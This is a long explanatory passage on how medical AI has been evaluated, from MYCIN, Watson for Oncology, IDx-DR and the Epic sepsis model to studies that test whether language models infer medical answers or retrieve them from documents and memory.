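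Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. A likely reason is that training works best where software can check the answers, which is also why the writing tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet are so hard. Hong's results fit this view. METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the gap can still grow if they improve faster on checkable ones.

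In Zhu's data, models' scores on GDPval's professional tasks correlated strongly with their scores on academic tests. This doesn't rule out a large gap between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks, because correlations ignore the level of the scores. If three models get 70%, 80% and 90% on checkable tasks and 10%, 15% and 20% on open-ended ones, the correlation is 1, even though all three are poor at open-ended work.

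## The clinical record of medical systems built for one purpose

In medicine, doctors can often find out later whether an answer was right, a check that many tests of AI lack. A biopsy, for instance, can show whether a shadow on a scan was cancer. Researchers have tested specialised medical systems since the 1970s. Some were about as good as experienced doctors at their one task. Others impressed their makers but did badly in other hospitals, or based their advice on the judgement of a few people.

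### Sensitivity, specificity and the reference standard

Researchers test a diagnostic system by comparing its diagnoses with an independent finding, called the reference standard. This may be a biopsy result, an expert panel's verdict, or any illness that appears over the next two years. Independence matters because the doctors who trained a system may share its mistakes and not notice them when they check its diagnoses.

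Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the system detects. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, a kind of damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. These are the results for the 819 patients who had both an answer from the system and a verdict from the reference standard:

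| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reported disease | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| System reported no disease | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The sensitivity was 87.4% (173 of 198), and the specificity was 89.5% (556 of 621). The trial's headline figures are 87.2% and 90.7% because the team adjusted both statistically. The adjustment to specificity accounted for the extra high-risk patients the team had recruited.

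A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely they are to have the disease. This probability is called the positive predictive value. Here it was 173 ÷ 238, or 73%, but it depends heavily on how common the disease is. If only 50 of 1,000 patients had it, the same system would detect about 44 of them and raise about 100 false alarms among the other 950, so only 31% of positive results would be correct.

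Many systems give a score instead of a yes or no, and someone has to choose the cut-off score that triggers an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more cases but causes more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) measures performance without requiring a choice of cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect system has an AUC of 1.

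### MYCIN's blinded examination

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Its knowledge consisted of hand-written rules. For example, if a bacterium was rod-shaped, lived without oxygen and did not hold the dye in a standard laboratory stain, one rule gave a certainty of 0.6 that it was *Bacteroides*.

When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as a + b × (1 − a). Certainties of 0.6 and 0.5 therefore gave 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8. The program worked backwards from its goal. To decide which organisms to treat, it looked for rules that could identify them, then for the facts those rules needed. If no other rule could supply a fact, it asked the doctor.

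An early evaluation of MYCIN's advice on blood infections was hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the computer. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) avoided this problem by blinding the judges. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. Each case received ten prescriptions, one from MYCIN, five from infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, three from less senior people and one from the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

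| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. With ten cases, that gap could easily be luck, so it is safer to say that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists. The judges often disagreed with each other, which helps explain why the top score was only 65%. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

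The doctors who had treated the patients also never missed a treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN was more selective, so its advice might have spared patients some side effects.

MYCIN's knowledge came from specialists, published cases and hundreds of patient records. In one case it had an advantage because the people who wrote its rules had included a drug combination they had read about in recent journals, which was not yet in textbooks. MYCIN also worked from summaries that somebody else had prepared, so the study did not test whether it could get the right facts from a sick patient.

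MYCIN never went into routine use. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as running only in a research setting. The blinded study answered some of the doubts about its accuracy, but Yu and colleagues still did not know whether doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patients, how much it would cost or who would be legally responsible. Hospitals also kept most of their records on paper, so a busy doctor would have had to type in the answers to a long series of questions. The study's result is now dated, but its design, in which outside experts judged answers without knowing who had given them, is still a good one.

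### What Watson for Oncology learned from

The day after Watson won *Jeopardy!*, IBM was advertising plans to apply its skills to health care (Lohr, 2021, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*). In 2012, the company agreed with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, to train a version that would recommend treatments. By 2018, 230 hospitals around the world were using Watson for Oncology.

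Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reported in 2017 that Watson's treatment recommendations came entirely from human trainers, who told the system how to treat patients with particular characteristics. But IBM promoted Watson as a machine that learned from huge amounts of medical data, and a senior vice president said that it "has ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results".

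The health news site STAT reported more detail from internal IBM presentations in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had invented the patients in Watson's training cases, which numbered 635 for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. One or two doctors had supplied the recommended treatments for each type of cancer, so Watson's advice reflected the preferences of very few people.

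According to *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), Watson's training cases were its "ground truth", but it could also search journals and guidelines for evidence that matched a patient and the treatments under consideration. A doctor who saw a recommendation next to a list of relevant articles could easily have assumed that Watson had based the recommendation on those articles.

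Memorial Sloan Kettering justified inventing patients by arguing that real records show how doctors treated people in the past, while standards of care change quickly, and that invented cases can include treatments the hospital rarely used. That is reasonable if the cases are representative, but according to the presentations, nobody had used statistics to decide how many were needed. The breast cancer module alone considered 270 patient attributes, such as genetic results and other illnesses, and a few hundred cases can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

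MYCIN also relied on knowledge that people had entered by hand, and it did well, so using such knowledge is no reason to dismiss a specialised system. But the people who supplied the knowledge deserve the credit, as Chollet argues about chess programs. IBM's customers had reason to think its system could read and draw conclusions, but they were mostly getting the opinions of a few New York specialists.

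In the best-known example of bad advice, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although bevacizumab's label warns of severe or fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was part of a system test and not advice about a real patient. In the presentations, STAT found references to "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" but no mention of harm to patients.

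### Why agreement with doctors is weak evidence

IBM's main evidence for Watson was a series of concordance studies, which measured how often its recommendations matched the treatments doctors chose. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson. Agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83% and was generally lower for older patients, advanced cancers and places where the recommended drugs were hard to get.

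A high rate of agreement with doctors does not show that a system chooses the best treatments. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites agreement of 93% for breast cancer in India and 96.9% for lung cancer in China. Suppose that a hospital's doctors choose the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients. A perfect system would agree with them about only those 80, while a system that copied all their mistakes would agree about all 100. Software that always agreed with the doctors could not improve their decisions, so a hospital that bought it for that purpose would have wasted its money.

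Disagreement is hard to interpret too. In the Chinese studies, the main reason for disagreement was cost, so Watson may have picked a good drug that the patient could not afford. Studies could also count any treatment that Watson listed as "recommended" or "for consideration" as a match, which made agreement easier to reach. IBM acknowledged in one of its internal presentations that its studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

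Suwanvecho and colleagues used a better method, in which a panel judged Watson's options and the doctors' treatments without knowing which was which. The patients had breast, colon, lung or rectal cancer and were treated at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. The co-authors included several IBM employees and Edward Shortliffe, who had created MYCIN.

| Result | Treatment pairs |
|---|---|
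| Watson and the doctors chose the same treatment (the panel did not review these) | 166 |
| Both treatments acceptable | 53 |
| Only the doctors' treatment acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's treatment acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |
| Total | 313 |

The panel rejected Watson's option in 75 pairs, or 24%, and the doctors' treatment in 47, or 15%. When the panel found both acceptable but preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times and the doctors' 14 times. Watson's acceptable suggestions were therefore about as good as the doctors', but it made more unacceptable ones. The comparison somewhat favoured the doctors, because the panel came from the same hospital and called a treatment acceptable if it followed the hospital's practice. A concordance figure alone would not have shown which choice was wrong when Watson and the doctors disagreed.

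Much simpler software often matched doctors' treatment choices at least as well. Wu and colleagues also looked at decision trees, which follow published guidelines to get from a patient's characteristics to a treatment. Most of these matched hospital teams' decisions in more than 80% of cases. After a French hospital group introduced one of them, OncoDoc2, the share of the group's decisions that followed guidelines rose from 79.2% to 93.4%. This result is more useful than a concordance rate because it shows a change in what doctors did, although other things may have changed at the same time.

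### The MD Anderson project and the end of Watson Health

A separate project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, the Oncology Expert Advisor, also used Watson. It was originally meant to help find treatments and clinical trials for patients with leukaemia, among others. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* gives the project's cost as more than $62.1 million.

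In a report released in early 2017, University of Texas auditors found that MD Anderson had mishandled contracts and purchasing. According to Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, they also noted that IBM had withdrawn its support and that doctors should not use the Watson system to treat patients. Lynda Chin, who had led the project, called it "a success technically" and said the auditors had judged a research experiment as an ordinary IT project.

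The auditors examined how the hospital spent its money, so the audit is not evidence that Watson gave bad medical advice, although people often cite it as proof. After more than four years and $62 million, the project still had not produced a system that doctors could use on patients.

In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business. TechTarget's *IBM offloads Watson Health business data, analytics* described the sale as the end of the company's efforts in health technology. The buyer, Francisco Partners, put the business into a new company, Merative. Becker's Hospital Review's *Francisco Partners completes acquisition of IBM Watson Health's data, assets* did not include Watson for Oncology in its list of Merative's products.

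### IDx-DR's trial in ordinary clinics

IDx-DR has a much narrower job than Watson for Oncology. It analyses four photographs, two of each eye, and gives one of three results: more than mild retinopathy, no more than mild retinopathy, or pictures too poor to judge. Separate detectors, most of them neural networks, identify signs such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their outputs into the result, and no doctor has to look at the pictures.

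In 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. Existing staff who had never photographed eyes took the photographs after four hours of training. The company that makes IDx-DR paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

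The reference standard also used far better images than the system did. Expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures and scans of the retina's thickness, which readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin assessed without knowing what IDx-DR had reported. The better images made the test harder, because the readers could see damage that was outside the system's photographs.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images, about ten points higher than in the clinics. In the laboratory, experts had set the reference standard from the same images given to the software. The trial also used less experienced photographers and included patients who had not been selected for clear images. A buyer who knew only the laboratory result would have expected the system to miss 3% of cases, but it missed about 13% in the clinics.

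Most of the cases IDx-DR missed were milder. It detected 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Earlier studies found sensitivities of 33% to 73% for eye specialists who examined patients directly, but the comparison is rough because the patients were different.

The trial measured a sensitivity of 87.2%, above its target of 85%. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance might have moved the result, ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial therefore gave good evidence that the sensitivity was above 75%, the level its statistical test had to rule out, but the true sensitivity could still have been a little below 85%. The reading centre gave no verdict on another 40 patients. Even if the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

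The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, in April 2018. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician's interpretation. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) cites the maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics. The maker accepts legal liability for the system's diagnoses, which settles a question that MYCIN's developers had left open.

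In the trial, IDx-DR did not flag six of the 11 patients who had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 who had possible early signs of macular degeneration, another eye disease. Nobody had built or tested the system to find those diseases, so these were not errors. But an eye doctor looking at the same photographs might have noticed these signs.

The trial measured accuracy, not whether patients kept their sight. A later randomised trial came closer to showing a benefit for patients. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%. That matters because fewer than half of patients have their eyes examined as often as they should.

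### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

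Doctors cannot perform biopsies on 106,000 mostly healthy women, so the trial also had to wait for the cancers that screening had missed to be diagnosed later. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

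The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, and there was no loss of specificity. Detecting more cancers does not always help patients, because screening can also find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble. It is somewhat reassuring that the gain in this trial was in invasive cancers and not in the earliest, non-invasive kind.

Interval cancers are a better test of benefit, because a useful extra detection should prevent one later. There were 12% fewer with AI, or roughly 82 women instead of 93. But the confidence interval ran from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%, so the reduction could easily be due to chance, and the trial does not prove that AI prevents interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues had planned to conclude that AI was no worse if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more, which they narrowly did.

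The software also gave radiologists 44% fewer readings to do, according to an earlier finding from the trial cited in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. (The article's headline is wrong about interval cancers.) A system that does no harm and saves almost half the reading would be worth having even if it detected no additional cancers.

The trial tested radiologists working with software, so it does not show how well the software would do alone. It also took place in one country with a well-organised screening programme, and it does not show whether fewer women died. Even so, it is some of the strongest evidence for any medical AI, because the researchers randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support and followed them long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed.

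### The Epic sepsis model in other hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail within hours, so hospitals want to catch it early. Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for many US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that calculates each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published much about how well it worked.

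In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, much closer to guessing than the figures Epic had reported. Patient Safety Solutions gives the sensitivity as 33% and the specificity as 83% at a cut-off within Epic's recommended range.

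In 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag 23 of them, miss 47 and raise about 158 false alarms. Staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model also gave little help to doctors who already knew their patients were ill. Only 7% of sepsis cases involved a patient whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time.

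The results differed from Epic's partly because the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals use to charge for treatment. A warning is useful only if it comes before sepsis begins, and in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were too imprecise to show when that was.

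The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a score could rise after somebody had noticed the problem. The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals used a similar shortcut. A model can predict a diagnosis quite well from what doctors are doing without giving them any new information.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Michigan's result was therefore not typical of every hospital, but the variation is itself a problem because a hospital could not know in advance how well the model would perform there.

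Epic released a second version in November 2022. As *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains, its developers replaced billing codes with a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train the model on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions in about 227,000 hospital visits at four US health systems:

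| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Correct alarms when the model catches 60% of sepsis cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. To catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts. Scores were also not comparable between hospitals. The cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or get far too many alerts.

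These results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. The model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who already had sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Every site had also tuned the model to its own patients beforehand, which is sensible but meant the study could not test whether one fixed model works everywhere. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

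According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations still had the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

### How much evidence cleared devices have

Few AI devices have had a trial like IDx-DR's. Most reach the US market by a quicker route, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the public summaries for 903 devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), and only 12 of those studies were randomised.

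Summaries can leave things out, and some makers run trials after clearance. Not every device needs a randomised trial. If software only measures the size of the heart on a scan, a careful comparison with expert measurements is probably enough. But if a device changes who gets treatment, its accuracy on stored images does not show whether patients will be better off.

The evidence for software that advises on cancer treatment has a similar gap. Wu and colleagues reviewed 59 studies covering about 23,000 patients, but the main result was usually the software's agreement with doctors or guidelines. The reviewers call for larger prospective studies that measure patient outcomes.

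The same four requirements apply to any medical AI, however general. Its makers should state what it is for, researchers should compare its results with an independent reference standard, hospitals that had no part in building it should test it, and studies should measure whether patients do better when it is used. IDx-DR's trial met the first three. The Swedish trial came closest to meeting the fourth. Watson for Oncology had a stated use but never had convincing evidence that it met the other three.

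Stating the intended use is easy for IDx-DR but very hard for a general model. Assistants such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which is based on a reference work for doctors, answer questions about almost any disease, and no single trial could cover them all. Researchers can test such a system on a sample of uses, but they need a reason to think the results carry over to the rest. The results for Epic's first model did not carry over reliably from one hospital to another, even though it was doing the same job.

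## Experiments that separate medical inference from retrieval

A correct medical answer does not show how a system arrived at it. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient on the cholesterol drug simvastatin can take the antibiotic clarithromycin. The answer is no, because clarithromycin blocks a liver enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, and the build-up can damage muscles. An AI assistant might have found this warning in a document it fetched, or its LLM might have reproduced it from training data. Or the warning might have been in neither place, and the LLM might have worked out the danger from the separate facts that clarithromycin blocks the enzyme and that the enzyme breaks down simvastatin.

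Whether a system infers a drug warning or retrieves it makes no difference to the answer when the warning is already published, but it does matter for an antibiotic approved last month. If nobody has written a warning yet, a system can notice the problem only by combining separate facts about the case. The explanation that comes with an answer doesn't show whether the system inferred it. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* points out that an LLM may reach the correct diagnosis from stored knowledge without giving any evidence for it. A model can also write a plausible derivation of something it remembered. So researchers change the documents or the question and check whether the answer changes as it should.

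### The same model with and without documents

*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 178 official guidelines from Brazil's public health system. The test uses pairs of statements, one true and one with a changed detail such as a dose. A model has to label each statement true or false, so guessing would score 50%.

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
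| Qwen2.5-14B, a small general model, without documents | 59.4% |
| The same model with guideline passages from a keyword search | 90.0% |
| The same model after extra training on rewritten guidelines, without documents | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without documents | 79.3% |

The small model's weights contained little about Brazilian guidelines, but with the documents it beat a much stronger model without them. Extra training put many of the same facts into the small model's weights. Neither improvement is evidence of inference, because the guidelines state the facts being tested. The experiment compares retrieval from documents with recall from weights, and retrieval works very well for local rules like these.

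Retrieved documents can also make answers worse. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of GPT-4o and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to 200 medical questions with and without a conventional RAG system. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements about the searches, citations and answers. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages retrieved were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. The share of GPT-4o's answers that the experts judged factual fell from 68% to 62% when it had the documents.

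The search ranked passages by their similarity to the question, but the fact a doctor needs may be in a passage that doesn't resemble the question. One patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious. The search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of that material in its answer.

Retrieved documents also led the models to leave out facts they could give without them. When the search missed the evidence for an essential fact, Llama included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it had no documents. Someone who saw only the RAG answers might have concluded that the model had not learned these facts.

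Conventional RAG clearly lowered the scores of stronger models. GPT-5.4 lost 2.6 percentage points on exam questions and 5.0 on published case challenges from the medical journal *JAMA*. The team then improved the system by rewriting the search query using the model's own initial reasoning and filtering out irrelevant passages. With this version, seven of nine models scored higher on the exam questions than they did without documents, but GPT-5.4 still scored about a point lower. Its success on these questions evidently did not depend on fetched documents. It could still have depended on memory, since the questions and cases were public and mostly covered established knowledge.

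Even with the improved search, finding the right document can require some of the same inference as answering the question. In one case, a child had ehrlichiosis, an infection spread by ticks, but the model's initial reasoning favoured parvovirus. The search therefore targeted parvovirus and missed the passages on ehrlichiosis.

### Planting a false fact

Researchers can test whether an answer came from a document by putting something in the document that appears nowhere else. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) did this in *ClashEval* with 1,294 questions, including 249 about drug doses from the clinical reference UpToDate. They asked each question first without a document, then with the correct document and with versions where they had altered the answer.

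One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the reference work gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document and 30 mg with the correct one. It answered 45 mg when the document gave that dose, but returned to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

A model that copied every document would score perfectly when the document was right, so the informative comparison is between correct and altered documents:

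| Model | Adopted a correct document when its own answer was wrong | Adopted a wrong document when its own answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 63% |

Claude Opus was much better than the other models at rejecting bad information, but it still gave up a correct answer almost a third of the time. Some of these errors are forgivable, since 45 mg is not an absurd figure and a doctor who half remembered a dose would also trust a respected reference work over their own memory. Models were more likely to reject the altered value when it was extreme or when they had been confident in their first answer, so they were doing more than copying. But all these models are from 2024 or earlier.

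Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added irrelevant sentences to medical exam questions. One question describes a boy with a urinary infection and asks what kind of virus caused it. In the added sentence, the boy jokingly compares the storyline of his favourite book to single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o treated the joke as a hint and chose a single-stranded DNA virus, even though it wrote that such a virus doesn't usually cause urinary infections.

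Sentences like this reduced accuracy by up to 17.9%, and telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference. The average drop was under 4% for commercial models and about 11% for general models that anyone can download. Most of the models also became less accurate when given passages from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, with effects ranging from a loss of 10.3% to a gain of 1.9%.

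Newer systems search in several steps and decide what to look for next. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), many models answered 169 radiology questions with and without such a system. With it, the models got the right answer more consistently on 45 questions and less consistently on 10. Results on most questions did not change. In the worst cases, however, many models switched to a wrong answer together. Agreement between models that use the same search system is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

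### A program that only looks things up

If documents improve a model's score, a very simple program might get much of the same benefit by copying from them. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in a study of epilepsy, *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*. Models had to read a description of a seizure and say which part of the brain it started in. Some also received three similar cases with the answers.

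The comparison program found the case with the most similar wording and copied its answer. It scored 55.7 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed and false identifications. But the collection contained duplicate descriptions and several cases from the same publications, so the program sometimes copied from a nearly identical case. Its score fell to 50.4 when the researchers prevented identical descriptions from serving as examples for one another, and to 49.0 when they did the same for cases from the same publication.

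Some of the benefit of fetching similar cases could therefore come from matching text, so a model that receives similar cases should have to beat the copying program on cases without close matches. Retrieval combined with reordering the brain regions in the prompt raised the score for six of seven models, but the improvement was statistically significant for only one under the stricter of two tests.

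### Replacing the right option

A model tested without access to documents can still draw on what it remembers. MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, has been public for years. Vals AI, which tests commercial models, has retired it because nearly all recent models score above 95%. Researchers have altered such questions to try to make them informative again.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers" and left the patient and the other options unchanged. A doctor checked 100 altered questions and kept the 68 in which the new option was the right choice.

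| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues took the drops as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning, which seems partly right. A model that can work out why reassurance is the best treatment for a patient should also be able to detect when reassurance is no longer on the list. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models that reason at length before answering, also had the smallest drops.

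However, a model that had simply memorised the exam would not be expected to score lower on the altered version. It would have noticed that the remembered answer was missing, or chosen the same letter as before, and been right either way. The altered version is also harder, because test-takers must be confident that every remaining option is wrong, whereas in the original they only have to find the option that looks best. The study had no human participants, so nobody knows how far doctors' scores would have fallen.

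### Questions that punish a habitual answer

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) compared models with doctors on 100 new questions, called mARC-QA. The questions are based on the *Einstellung* effect, in which a familiar method stops people from seeing that a problem needs a different one. Each question contains cues for a standard response and a fact that makes it wrong. The team kept only questions that at least two of three doctors considered reasonable for a new medical graduate, so that the test would not depend on obscure knowledge.

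One question describes a patient taking a blood thinner, which normally raises concern about bleeding in the brain, but this patient was born without a brain, so such bleeding is impossible. Another involves a doubtful blood pressure reading in a patient with amputated limbs. OpenAI's o1 suggested repeating the measurement on the forehead with a special cuff, but no such cuff exists. Just over half of the questions include an option to gather more information first.

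Five doctors averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Several others did no better than guessing. The models were also overconfident, consistently giving the same wrong answers when asked 15 times.

Five doctors are a small group, and on the 20 questions that most of them got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% compared with the doctors' 36%, so the models were not worse at everything. The test as a whole is still better evidence about inference than the altered exam, because its questions are new and require little specialised knowledge, and it has a human comparison.

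### What altered questions show about newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the "None of the other answers" test on 2026 models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) included mARC-QA in its comparison of 61 models. They averaged 36.8% on it, well below their 78.4% average on MedQA. Many of the models were small, so the average is a poor guide to how the leading ones perform.

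*MedEinst* (2026) also tests for habitual answers, using pairs of cases in which a key piece of evidence changes the diagnosis. Weaker reasoning sometimes omitted that evidence. In a more sophisticated error, GPT-5 mentioned the contradictory evidence but invented a biological mechanism to make it fit the wrong diagnosis. A longer explanation therefore does not always indicate better inference.

The most recent models have done noticeably worse on new questions than on published ones. Mercor, a company that sells expert-written data to AI developers, wrote 200 new questions that combine medical images with details about a patient:

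| Model | Published questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.5% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.2% | 62.1% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest of the four on the old questions but came third on the new ones. This could mean it benefited most from familiarity with the published test. But the new questions may also be harder, and with 200 of them, each score could easily be off by six or seven points. Results from doctors on both sets would help separate these explanations.

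Another approach is to test knowledge and inference separately. If a model correctly identifies a dose as dangerous but still accepts a prescription for it, missing knowledge does not explain the error. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports that models repeatedly failed at four kinds of clinical inference even when they had the relevant knowledge. It concludes that making models larger will not be enough, because they lack the right internal structure. That conclusion goes too far. The failures are informative about the few models tested, but they cannot show that no larger or differently trained model could succeed.

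### Conclusions from many studies at once

Some medical questions have answers that no single study contains. Suppose two trials of equal size each find that a drug reduces pain by 2 points on a scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 4.4. Neither trial alone rules out that the drug does nothing. Combining them leaves the estimate at 2 points but narrows the interval to between 0.3 and 3.7, which rules out zero effect.

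In a systematic review, researchers look for every relevant study, select those that meet criteria set in advance, extract the results and combine them if that makes sense. Cochrane, an international network, publishes some of the most respected reviews. These reviews are a useful reference standard because researchers can give an AI system the same studies and check whether it reaches the same conclusions.

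In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tried to separate inference from retrieval by giving 24 LLMs questions built from 100 systematic reviews, along with the studies behind them. Performance tended to fall as the studies got longer, and extra medical training made it worse. Unlike human experts, the models also failed to treat low-quality studies with suspicion. Summarising the findings was therefore not the main difficulty, since a reviewer also has to judge how much weight each study deserves.

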